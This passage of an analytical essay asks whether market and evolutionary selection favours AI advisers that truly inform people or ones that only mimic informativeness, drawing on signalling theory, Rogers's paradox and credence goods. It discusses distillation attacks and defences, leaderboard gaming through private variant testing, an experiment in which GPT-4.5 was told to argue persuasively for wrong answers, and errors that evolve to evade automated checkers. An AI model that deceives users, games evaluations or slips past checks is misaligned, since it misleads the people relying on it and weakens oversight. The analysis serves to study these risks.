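where each is measured per unit of activity. If aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, at least a third of AI activity has to be aligned. The 40% selected under perfect targeting is enough, but the 28% selected at 90% accuracy is not. If the good and the harm are equal, people need half, and even perfect targeting falls short.

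What happens next depends on whether AI needs people. If it can outgrow them without their help, and its aligned share is too low, the human population declines towards zero. If it relies entirely on people to restore it, human decline makes each shock more damaging to AI. The AI population then shrinks, its harmful influence weakens, and people survive, though they may not prosper.

To find out how often selection provides enough alignment, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters from wide ranges, with no normal-time rewards and no self-restoration. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of them, and enough alignment for people in 2.4%. A normal-time reward of 20% raised that 2.4% to 36.4%. Nobody has measured most of the parameters and the ranges are illustrative, so these percentages aren't probabilities of real outcomes. But they suggest that regular rewards would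 be much more reliable than gratitude after a disaster.

### Weak points in the model

The insurance argument requires copies of a model to act independently, so that 40% of them can help while the rest don't, but copies of one model often behave alike. Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage whose copies all take the same action in each generation, and find that selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the same shocks and costs and no rewards, selection favours full alignment only if targeting accuracy is above about 92.5%. At 90% accuracy, independent copies would help 28% of the time, but coordinated copies wouldn't help at all.

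The shocks are also hard to identify in practice. There is no record of failures that would have wiped out an entire AI lineage if people hadn't restored it. A company can usually restart a failed model from stored files, and it has a commercial reason to do so whether or not the model helped anyone, so the targeting accuracy of human restoration would be near one half. Customers also renew whole products and rarely reward individual copies, so a helpful copy may do no better than an unhelpful one in the same product.

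Selection in the model is slow. If a generation lasts three months to a year, a shock that comes once in 50 generations comes about every 12 to 50 years, and less helpful lineages become more common between shocks. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after direct human control ends. The population typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to the favoured aligned share, which is at least 150 years even at three months per generation. Developers will probably redesign their systems many times before this kind of selection has much effect.

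A shared benefit that raises every lineage's growth by the same factor can't change their relative sizes, whether or not there are shocks and however the copies coordinate. This part of the argument applies to any AI company that pays to help people who then spend the proceeds elsewhere.

### From helping to informing

The model is about help in general, and its examples include public-health services and infrastructure maintenance. People can benefit from both without learning anything. If the sound adviser's owner replaced it with a system that managed customers' savings directly, the customers might end up just as rich and renew just as often. Selection for alignment could therefore produce AI that acts well on people's behalf but tells them very little.

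If we read "aligned" as "informative", c is whatever the lineage gives up by informing people, which could include the cost of research or sales lost because the truth was unwelcome. It might be small, because a true answer can take as little computing power as a flattering one, and a reputation for accuracy may attract customers. If the lineage can't restore itself, the targeting accuracy needed for some alignment falls towards one half as c approaches zero, so customers who are only slightly better than chance at recognising good information could be enough.

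The reward is also limited by how much the information helps customers. The gambler would give up as much as 17.5% of their money before each bet for a wire that is right 80% of the time, but only about 2% for one that is right 60% of the time. If a forecast costs more to produce than customers gain from it, accurate targeting cannot make it profitable unless customers overestimate its value.

Accurate targeting is probably harder for information than for other kinds of help. Hospital managers can see whether their computers are working again, but a pension customer may not know for decades whether the advice was good. People also misjudge who informed them for other reasons. The model assumes that targeting accuracy is at least one half, so people do no worse than chance. But in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, satisfaction rose while the advice got worse. If people support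 misleading systems more often than informative ones, r is negative, and raising the reward makes things worse.

Information also differs from most services because other people can repeat it. A repair crew has to do its work again for each customer, but a forecast that took a lot of work to produce can be passed on with almost none, and whoever passes it on can collect the reward.

### Why copying may not leave anyone better informed

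Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, studied this problem with an imaginary animal called the snerdwump. Snerdwumps live in a changing environment and do well only if their behaviour suits it. Some learn from the environment directly, which always gives the right answer but takes time and energy. Others copy a member of the previous generation, which uses less of both but can leave them with outdated behaviour.

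Suppose a snerdwump with the right behaviour has a fitness of 2 and one with the wrong behaviour has a fitness of 0. Learning directly lowers fitness by 0.5, so learners have a fitness of 1.5. The environment has a 10% chance of resetting at random in each generation, and a reset makes older knowledge worthless. If copying doesn't lower fitness, the first copier in a population of learners has an expected fitness of 1.9, because its behaviour is only one generation old and is probably still right.

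Copiers therefore spread. As they do, more of them copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Their fitness falls until it equals the learners' fitness, which in this example happens when 89% of the population are copiers. Both groups then have an average fitness of 1.5, the same as if nobody had ever copied, even though copying gave its first users an advantage. This result is known as Rogers's paradox.

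The learners supply all the information in this population and receive nothing for it. If copiers had to give them something in return, more snerdwumps would learn directly, and the population's information would be more up to date.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI system to a simulation of this kind. A thousand agents could learn about the world themselves, with a small penalty and a 66% chance of success, or ask the AI without a penalty. The AI learned from the whole population, so its answers were as good as the population's average. About 58% of the agents ended up with the right behaviour, the same as in a population without AI. Reducing the penalty for using the AI relative to the penalty for learning from other people didn't change this.

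Making the AI unavailable whenever people could expect to do better by learning for themselves also didn't help. People relied on the AI much less, but collective understanding stayed the same. It did improve when people looked at the AI's answer and investigated for themselves if it was wrong. This requires them to recognise a wrong answer, which is often the difficult part.

Collective understanding also rose substantially when the AI could learn about the world for itself, provided it used few resources to do so and usually got the right answer. Some AI systems already do a version of this when they run code to see whether it works. But an AI that used few resources to learn and often reached false conclusions made the population worse informed, unless people checked its answers.

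Collins and colleagues also simulated a loss of skill, in which each use of the AI reduced a person's own chance of learning successfully by a tenth. Collective understanding fell, even though people were checking the AI's answers. It recovered when people could also learn from one another. Learning this way took more resources but didn't damage their skills, and over time they came to prefer it.

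*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) later simulated several AI systems and people with different learning strategies. The simulation reproduced the paradox, but matching each learner to a suitable system raised collective understanding. Such matching again depends on knowing which source is good for which learner.

### Paying informers with attention

People who find things out can also be rewarded with attention. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* (de Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2021) models agents who forecast whether something will happen. Informed agents make up their own minds, and followers adopt the majority view of the agents they listen to. If agents value being listened to, some will keep seeking information even when following others would make their forecasts more accurate.

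However, informed agents don't reliably gain an audience when others judge sources by their records. In one version of the model, 98% of agents are followers, informed agents are right 52% of the time, and everyone tends to drop the source with the worst recent record. The informed agents lose most of their audience, although they end up more accurate on average than the followers.

Followers tend to be right or wrong together, so their records stay close. An informed agent who is wrong alone falls to the bottom of the list and gets dropped, but being right alone brings no comparable advantage. An AI adviser that disagreed with its competitors could lose customers in the same way, even if it was right slightly more often.

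de Courson and colleagues found a solution in which agents prefer sources whose opinions differ from the majority's. Originality is a sign that a source isn't merely following the others. Under some conditions, this preference and the reward of an audience sustain a stable mixture of followers and informed agents. The informed agents have to be right often enough, and the desire for an audience can't be too weak or too strong.

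### Copying between AI companies

AI companies copy one another through distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they can also distil a competitor's.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic wrote that distillation lets a competitor acquire capabilities for a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made similar allegations against six Chinese companies. Both accounts come from one side of a commercial and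 political rivalry, but they agree that copying saves a great deal of money.

Accurate targeting doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the sound adviser's owner spends heavily on research and a rival distils the result. The rival's customers get nearly the same advice and make nearly the same gains, so they are right to reward the rival for informing them. But the rival can charge less because it hasn't paid for the research. Even customers who always rewarded the system that informed them would then select for systems that pass on useful information rather than systems that discover it.

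The original developer may also be worse off than Rogers's learners. A snerdwump that learns directly has the same fitness however many others copy it, but a distilled model can take the developer's customers. The developer's main protection is the delay before a copy appears. If that takes six months, the developer can sell the original without competition from the copy during that time, which may bring in enough to pay for the research.

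Developers can also make copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The methods protect the reasoning a model writes before its answer, the part distillers most want. According to Anthropic's own measurements, reported by 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

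The gap is only about nine points, so a rival can still learn a lot from summaries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that simple attacks, using data easily obtained from current services, could improve a model's reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden reasoning. Some defences that seemed to work failed when the copier trained its model further. The paper concludes that a defence probably won't work if the outputs reveal enough to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

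This is difficult for developers because the same reasoning can be useful to honest customers. Someone whose AI adviser recommends paying off a loan early could read the full reasoning to check whether the adviser used the right interest rate. A summary might leave the rate out. The US agencies go further and recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A company that wrongly suspected an ordinary customer would deliberately give that customer worse information.

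Defence also costs the developer money, since distillers are paying customers. According to 许, Anthropic said it had turned away trillions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) of paid traffic, and acknowledged that doing nothing would be easier. Distillers blocked by one company can move to another with weaker defences. Like careful evaluation, protection against copying therefore has some features of a public good. The company that provides it bears the full cost, and it achieves little unless others do the same.

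AI companies can also be the copiers. Suppose a small website tests savings accounts every month and earns its money from advertisements. An AI adviser reads the results and gives them to its customers, who no longer need to visit the site. The customers are as well informed as before, and the adviser may deserve their renewals for finding the results and explaining them clearly. But the website has lost the income that paid for the tests.

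The adviser could share its revenue with the site, as copiers in Rogers's model could pay learners. But it has little reason to do so alone if competing advisers use the same results for free. If the site then closes, all the advisers can keep recommending the account that paid the best rate in the last month anyone checked.

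## Imitating useful information

A company that distils a rival's adviser still passes on real information. It could save more money by copying only what makes the adviser convincing, such as the exact figures, the lists of sources and the calm tone. The copy would be a mimic, a sender that shows the signs of being informative but isn't. If customers can't tell the two apart, the mimic has the advantage because it is cheaper to make.

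Animals face a similar problem, because a weak stag would gain by seeming strong and a harmless insect would gain by seeming poisonous. Biologists have long disagreed about why animals respond to one another's signals at all.

### What keeps a signal honest

In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs treated signals as a way for one animal to manipulate another for its own benefit. Amotz Zahavi had argued, by contrast, that signals are reliable because they are wasteful, and only an animal in good condition can bear the waste. A peacock with an enormous tail, for example, has shown that it can survive despite the tail. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, tried to settle the dispute with a mathematical model, which largely supported Zahavi.

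Females in the model can't see a male's quality, q, so they judge him by how much he advertises. In Grafen's worked example, q is the male's chance of survival, and advertising at level a lowers it to qᵃ. Suppose the number of mates he gets is proportional to the cube of the quality females believe he has. At equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, better males advertise more and females judge every male correctly. If q ranges from 20% to 80%, the best male advertises at a level of about 6.9, which cuts his chance of survival to 21%. The worst male could pass for the best by advertising as much, but his chance of surviving to mate would be about 1 in 70,000.

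The display works because it is much harder for a low-quality male to produce than for a high-quality one. But an AI system's fluent, assured paragraph is about equally hard to write whether it is true or false.

Signals can also stay honest when honest signallers give up almost nothing to send them. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that honesty depends on how much a liar would lose. In the paper's simplest example, an animal can claim any quality up to its true one without harm, but a higher claim kills it, so every animal tells the truth. The black bibs of male sparrows work in a similar way. A large bib takes little to grow, but other sparrows attack a weak bird that has one.

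In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues treat Zahavi's handicap as one of several ways to keep signals honest. They say its early supporters were wrong to think it explained every costly signal, and that receivers can punish a liar just by ignoring its later signals. A customer can punish a seller in much the same way by cancelling a subscription.

Sparrows can punish a false claim because they can test it by starting a fight, but a peahen cannot test a male's genes before she mates. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that signals will take little effort or risk to produce where both sides want the same outcome or the receiver can verify the claim, and more elsewhere. Their human example is a dealer who says a car does 30 miles to the gallon when it does 20. The buyer may find out and then sue the dealer or warn the neighbours. If AI advice works like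 this, its honesty depends on how easily customers can find the errors.

*Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (Johnstone and Grafen, 1993) weakened the conclusion of Grafen's earlier model. When signallers use several strategies, a stable signal needs to be honest only "on average", and perfect honesty will almost never occur. That leaves room for some mimics, which raises the question of how many there can be.

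### Mimics and their models

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species (the mimic) looks like a poisonous one (the model), and predators avoid both. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) describes a classic demonstration by Brower, who fed mealworms to starlings. The models were mealworms he dipped in bitter quinine, and the mimics were palatable mealworms that resembled them. While mimics were rare, nearly all of them survived. As they became more common, the starlings ate a larger share of them.

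Mimics benefit less as they become more common, because predators respond to what the warning usually means. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence. Falk and colleagues point out that the effect depends on the ratio of mimics to models, not on how rare the mimics are compared with other forms of their own species. So a market with many sound advisers can support more mimics than a market with few.

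An AI mimic imitates something worth having, unlike most textbook mimics, which imitate something dangerous. Some male bluegill sunfish are a closer comparison because they pass as females, which lets them approach another male's nest and fertilise eggs there.

Mimics also harm the animals they copy. Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020), in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, note that every mimic makes the warning less informative, until predators do better by finding another way to tell prey apart. In their simulations of predators and harmless prey, the prey kept evolving towards whatever appearance the predators avoided, and the predators kept changing what they avoided. Something similar could happen to sound advisers. Once every adviser lists its sources, customers learn very little from a list of sources, and the sound adviser needs a new sign of quality that is harder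 to copy.

Researchers have disagreed about whether honest and cheating signallers can coexist in a stable mixture. Some simulations of animal contests produced such mixtures and others did not. Számadó (2017) reran the simulations under different assumptions in *When honesty and cheating pay off* and found that both honest and mixed populations evolve readily. The outcome depended mostly on how much the animals stood to lose or gain by fighting and on which strategies were present at the start.

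The mixture can consist of some individuals that always cheat, or of individuals that each cheat some of the time. AI seems closer to the second case. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a language model to score the accuracy of answers on Arena, a website where people compare AI models. More capable models were more accurate on average, but most of the variation in accuracy was between answers from the same model. The same model can therefore give useful information in one answer and only imitate it in another, so customers who have picked the best model still have to decide which of its answers to believe.

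### The cost of checking

Zahavi and Grafen concentrated on the burden that signalling places on the sender. Marian Stamp Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, pointed out that assessing signals burdens receivers too. A stag can judge a rival's strength by how fast he roars, but the rival roars at his full rate only if the challenger does too, which may exhaust both. When a thorough assessment is demanding and adds little information, animals settle for signs that are easier to assess but less reliable. They still probe occasionally, which catches some cheats. But probing is worthwhile only when cheats are fairly common, so a few always remain.

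We can apply this to AI with an invented example. Suppose a user gains 10 from a right answer, loses 30 from a convincing wrong one, and loses 2 by running a check that catches every error. If a share w of the answers is wrong, the user's average gain per answer is as follows.

| What the user does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Trusts every answer | 10(1 − w) − 30w = 10 − 40w |
| Checks every answer | 10(1 − w) − 2 = 8 − 10w |
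| Ignores the adviser | 0 |

Once more than 25% of answers are wrong (w > 25%), trusting them unchecked is worse than ignoring them, so users stop doing it. But they have a reason to start checking well before that. A check prevents an average loss of 30w and uses up 2, so checking is better than trusting once w exceeds 2/30, or about 6.7%. If 5% of answers are wrong, trusting yields an average of 8 per answer and checking yields 7.5. If 10% are wrong, trusting yields 6 and checking yields 7.

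Sensible users therefore tolerate an error rate of up to 6.7%. While nobody checks, an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time gets no more business than one wrong 6% of the time. If accuracy costs money, selection favours the less accurate adviser, and errors become more common until checking is worthwhile. When everyone checks, wrong advice earns nothing, and errors become rarer again. The error rate should end up near 6.7%.

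The advisers' costs determine how often users check when right and wrong answers earn the same. Suppose an adviser receives 1 for every answer a user accepts, and spends 0.3 on a right answer but 0.1 on a convincing wrong one. A right answer then earns 0.7. A wrong answer earns 0.9 minus the share of answers that users check, so the two earn the same when users check 20% of answers.

Now suppose that a regulator also fines the adviser 1 for every error that a check finds. Right and wrong answers then earn the same when users check 10% of the time, so users check half as often as before. The long-run error rate is still 6.7%, because the fine doesn't change what a check costs users or saves them. In this model, that rate falls only if checks become cheaper or users lose more from errors.

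The share of errors that users tolerate is the cost of a check divided by the loss from an undetected error, so it is higher when little is at stake. If a wrong answer caused a loss of only 3, users would tolerate errors in two answers out of three. Dawkins and Guilford mention a parallel in birds. When food is scattered rather than in one rich patch, birds have less to gain by exposing a cheat, so they are more likely to respect a rival's plumage badge. A bank that buys an AI adviser for its account holders may also have little to gain from checking, and could rationally skip checks that would be well worthwhile for the account holders.

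Animals also check each other less often by remembering past contests. Hens fight when they first meet, and then each hen keeps to her place in the pecking order. Stags can't rely on memory because they eat so little in the mating season that their condition changes quickly. An AI adviser may change quickly too. If its owner replaces the underlying model every few months, a good record with the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

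### When quality becomes visible

The example assumes that the same check is available for every answer, but products differ in how easily buyers can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can see before paying, from experience goods, whose quality they can see only through use. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers may never learn, even after using them. For example, a patient whose surgeon removes an appendix usually can't tell whether the operation was necessary. Like the worked example, Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* implies that some dishonesty can survive competition when monitoring is expensive.

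| Type of good | When quality shows | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Before the user relies on it | Code for which the user already has good tests, a proof that a proof-checking program accepts |
| Experience | Soon after use | A recipe, a route, instructions for fixing a tap |
| Credence | Years later, or never | A diagnosis of something that would have cleared up anyway, a contract clause that no court ever examines, much pension advice |

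Selection for accuracy should be strongest at the top of the table. Mimics can't sell code that fails the buyer's tests. But one product can belong in several rows. A program may pass every test and still have a security hole that nobody finds for years, so the market may select for working code but hardly at all for safe code.

Customers can discover errors in experience goods, but only slowly when errors are rare. Suppose one adviser gives wrong repair instructions 2% of the time and another 6% of the time. After 20 repairs, a customer of the better adviser has a 67% chance of having seen no errors, and a customer of the worse one still has a 29% chance. Customers can learn faster if they pool their experiences, as the car buyer and the neighbours did.

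Which row an answer belongs in also depends on the user. A doctor can judge an answer about drug doses by reading it, but for most patients the same answer is a credence good.

### Whether people can tell

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn which adviser to believe. Students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on science, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student, on a question the student had felt unsure about.

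In one experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation, while in the next, 128 students never saw it. The table shows the share of students who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Adviser's record so far | Students saw the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

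Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did the adviser no harm at all. In terms of Lo and Zhao's model, people like these would have a targeting accuracy near one half, the level at which selection favours no helpfulness. With feedback they did much better, although an adviser that had been wrong every time still persuaded most of them. (Because they were unsure of this last question, about 40% might have changed their answer by chance.)

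Being right gave the adviser no clear advantage in the fifth conversation. In the experiment with feedback, it persuaded 82% of students when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be chance. Being right did help in the first conversations, which were about questions students had felt sure they could answer. When the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can detect a false argument when they know enough about the subject to test it. People usually ask for advice about things they don't know, so they are least able to detect false arguments when they most need to.

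Older research was more encouraging. Yaniv and Kleinberger reported in 2000 that people guessing the dates of historical events could recognise poor advisers without any feedback. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450, for example, is obviously unreliable. Jones and colleagues suspect that a fluent explanation from a language model can persuade people despite such an error. In a later experiment, they found that conversations with the model were much more persuasive than a message that only recommended an answer. In another, people followed advice from language models 83% of the time and from other people 65% of the time.

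These experiments may overstate the danger in ordinary use. The adviser had instructions to persuade with any argument, true or false, and most deployed systems are right far more often than the worst adviser here. But a mimic that is right 93% of the time would be harder to recognise than one that is always wrong.

The experiments also show why the three types of goods matter. Jones and colleagues note that the immediate, clear feedback in their first experiment is rare outside the laboratory. Even when a result comes, it may have several causes, so someone who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the AI's interview tips were to blame. Many historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

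### Votes and leaderboards

Public leaderboards turn many people's judgments into a score that developers can use to select models. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor then votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterwards. This prevents a famous name from winning votes. But people usually vote before they have acted on either answer, so a false answer that reads well can win.

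Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Answers with more bold text tended to win. Each standard deviation increase in bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, after allowing for length, vocabulary, other formatting and which model wrote the answer. An increase of that size turns a 50% chance of winning into about 53%. A more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%, and greater length by 8%.

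In a simpler analysis, the link with bold text was especially strong for politics, law and health, where answers are often hard to verify. But it was weak for business and finance, so the difficulty of checking answers can't fully explain it. The link was also much weaker when people had exchanged several messages with the models before voting. People may rely less on appearance once they have other evidence, but Zilinskas and colleagues warn that people choose which conversations to continue, so longer conversations may differ in other ways.

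Adjusting for all the measured style features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. The evidence doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is a better guide to ability. Across 38 models, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.64. Better models may also lay out their answers more clearly, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality. The correlation of 0.72 suggests that voters reward ability to a considerable extent.

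The correlation could weaken if developers select for votes, since bold text is much easier to copy than knowledge. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment that could measure this risk by showing people the same content with different formatting.

Developers can also raise their scores without improving their models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites the finding in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good variants, and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 19 points too high. A company that submits one model gets no such boost, so a company's rank depends partly on how many variants it tests.

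The site also showed visitors the companies' closed models more often than openly available ones, which gave those companies more data about what Arena voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* concluded that developers were fitting their models to the site rather than making them better in general. A mimic similarly evolves towards the appearance that its particular audience accepts.

### Cheaper checks

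Mimics will not necessarily prosper. The tolerated error rate depends on the cost of checking, which AI could greatly reduce. A second system might look up every source an adviser cites, repeat its calculations and run its code. If this reduced the cost of a complete check from 2 to 0.1 in the worked example, checking would be worthwhile whenever more than about one answer in 300 was wrong, instead of one in 15. Selection for accuracy would then continue until errors fell to that lower rate.

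The experiments give this argument some support. Students who saw the correct answers learned to discount the bad adviser, and in the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, raters who saw the outcome of a purchase rewarded better advice. But the researchers supplied the correct answers and outcomes, which a checking tool would have to find itself.

A real checker will miss some errors. If it catches a share d of them, checking is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds the cost of a check divided by 30d. A check that costs 0.1 and catches only one error in five is worthwhile once 1.7% of answers are wrong, so even a weak check can help if its cost is low enough. A check that costs 2 and catches fewer than about 27% of errors is never worthwhile here, because users would stop relying on the adviser before the error rate was high enough to justify checking.

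The greater difficulty is that selection also acts on the errors. Advisers lose business when the checker catches their mistakes but not when it misses them, so over time more of the remaining errors are the kind it misses. If the cheap checker eventually catches only one error in a hundred, it is no longer worth even 0.1, and the error rate can rise back to 6.7%, where the old check at a cost of 2 becomes worthwhile again. The chase between predators and mimics would then have resumed, with the checking software in the predators' role.

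Several different checkers would be harder to evade than one. Two that each catch 80% of errors together catch 96% if their failures are independent, but only 80% if they miss the same errors. Checkers built on the same model as the adviser may well share its mistakes. Users can test a checker by giving it answers with planted errors, but only for the kinds of error they can think of.

Cheaper checks could also turn part of a credence good into a search good. A checker could confirm today that a pension adviser had quoted the right tax rule and calculated the interest correctly, and customers could select for advisers that get those things right. But it couldn't determine whether a customer who retires at 60 on the adviser's recommendation will run out of savings.

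## Lasting without informing, by durability and lock-in

Unlike mimics, some systems last without having to keep convincing people. A bank might run the same chatbot for ten years because nobody remembers which other programs depend on it. The chatbot has no descendants, and its answers may have been out of date since the first year.

### Selection when nothing reproduces

Lewontin's conditions refer to parents and offspring, so they are hard to apply to some living things. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, is a single plant that has lasted for thousands of years by sending up new trunks from its roots. Because of cases like this, Bouchard (2008) suggested assessing fitness by how long lineages persist, in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*.

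Survival alone can select for chatbots that are hard to remove. Suppose companies install 1,000 chatbots and never copy or replace them. Half are hard to remove, and 90% of these survive each year, compared with 60% of the others. After five years, about 295 of the hard-to-remove chatbots and 39 of the others are left, so the hard-to-remove share has risen from 50% to 88%.

Many philosophers of biology don't find this very interesting. In *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence*, Neto and Doolittle (2022) describe the objection that if a population never reproduces, it can only dwindle, and that survival can't explain where a useful trait came from. For example, only 334 of the chatbots are left, and none is harder to remove than it was at the start. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) call selection by survival almost a tautology, since whatever survives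 must have properties that let it survive. They think it explains more if the survivors also change.

Neto and Doolittle answer the objection with a thought experiment about a billion bacteria in a chemostat. Fresh nutrients flow in and cells flow out, so the number of cells stays constant. A subclone, which is one cell and all its descendants, can grow or die out, but it doesn't reproduce as a whole. Eventually a single subclone fills the vessel.

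A subclone can last by dividing fast or by sticking to the wall, where the outflow can't easily remove its cells. One that sticks to the wall can outlast others whose cells divide faster. Its cells also keep mutating and reproducing, so it can acquire new traits. Its persistence therefore still depends largely on reproduction, but of the cells within it. An AI product could last in a similar way if it were built into a bank's payroll system, which would make it hard to remove, and its owner kept replacing the models and prompts inside it.

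In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, the computer scientist Rudy Arthur (2026) describes selection without a population. He requires only that a system's features vary at random, that some states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. Because short-lived states soon change, an observer will usually find the system in a long-lasting one.

He shows how powerful this can be with just one combination lock, in an example adapted from Richard Dawkins. The lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each, and someone spins them at random once a second. If all the wheels must be right at the same time, this takes about 10²⁵ years on average. If each wheel stays put once it is right, it takes about ten minutes when the wheels must be set in order, and about a minute and a half when any order will do. But if the correct wheels slip too often, the search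 is no better than guessing.

A company might have a single support chatbot whose instructions someone rewrites more or less at random whenever complaints pile up. Suppose blunt, accurate instructions last two months before a rewrite, and soothing, vague ones last ten. If each rewrite is equally likely to produce either kind, the chatbot will be soothing and vague 83% of the time, even though nobody copied it or wanted vague answers. If customers complained more about wrong answers than about unwelcome ones, the same process would favour accuracy.

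Lasting can also lead to copying. *How Information Evolves* (2026) models a process in which longer-lived patterns are reused more often to build new ones, without any explicit measure of fitness. A prompt that has been in a company's shared library for years has had more chances to end up in new products than one deleted after a week.

### Functional information

*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) proposes a law of nature that would cover minerals and stars as well as living things. The paper describes three kinds of selection.

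The simplest kind of selection is for static persistence. A mineral that formed deep in the Earth can last at the surface because it has no easy way to turn into something more stable. Dynamic persistence, as in a star or a hurricane, requires a continuous supply of energy, and selection favours whatever processes keep the system going. Selection also favours systems that generate novelty, because new functions may give them new sources of energy or new ways to avoid breaking down.

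A model's weights can persist statically on a disk, while a running AI service persists dynamically, since it needs electricity, repairs and money. Processing information is one way to keep a dynamic system going, but Wong and colleagues list others. A fire keeps burning by heating the fuel next to it, without using any information about the forest.

Their proposed law is that a system's functional information will increase if many of its possible configurations undergo selection for some function. Functional information measures how rare a given level of performance is. If F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform function x at least as well as level Eₓ, then

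I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ).

Suppose there are 1,024 possible sets of instructions for a chatbot, and eight of them keep at least 90% of customers for a year. That is one in 128, so those eight have 7 bits of functional information for keeping customers. If one of the eight informs customers no better than the worst of the 1,024, it has zero bits of functional information for informing them.

Wong and colleagues say that functional information is defined only for a particular function. An enzyme that is very good at one reaction has little or no functional information for most others. The proposed law could therefore hold while AI systems became less useful to people, because functional information would measure how unusually good the systems were at being kept. Unlike mutual information, it doesn't require a link between a cue and the state of the world.

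In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) treat the proposal as a helpful way to describe systems without clear lines of descent, but not as a new evolutionary process. They consider Darwinian selection the most efficient way for adaptations to build up where heredity is strong. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is also hard to apply, because calculating functional information requires knowing how well every possible configuration would perform, and nobody knows this for most complex systems.

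### Survivors that commit to little

In *Why Does Life Exist?*, Bennett (2026) accepts a version of the law but denies that it is about complexity. He argues that the systems that survive tend to be those that did not overcommit.

Bennett describes a system by its policy, the set of commitments built into it. U is the set of outcomes that the system hasn't yet faced, and B is the part of U that its policy still allows. Later, some of the outcomes in U become requirements, and the system survives only if all of them are in B. If every possible set of new requirements is equally likely, the chance of survival is

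2^(|B| − |U|),

where the vertical bars mean the number of outcomes in each set.

Each outcome has an even chance of becoming a requirement, so each one that a policy rules out halves its chance of survival. With ten untested outcomes, a policy that rules out one survives half the time, and a policy that rules out four survives one time in 16. Bennett also compared policies in small artificial worlds with 48 outcomes each. Choosing the policy that left the most options open raised the average log survival probability by 1.67 bits compared with choosing at random, roughly a threefold improvement.

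This looks bad for useful information, because informing people means ruling out possibilities. An adviser that says interest rates will rise next year has made a prediction that could be wrong. If it says only that rates may rise or fall, depending on economic conditions, it tells its customers nothing, because that is compatible with any outcome.

However, the argument assumes that nobody knows which requirements are coming. Suppose one policy rules out a single outcome that has a 90% chance of being required, and another rules out four that have a 10% chance each. The first survives 10% of the time and the second about 66%, despite its extra commitments. Bennett recognises that the ordering can reverse if novelty has enough structure. The formula also leaves out any reward for committing. Customers may well leave an adviser that never tells them anything definite, and vagueness would then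 be a commitment that made the adviser less likely to last.

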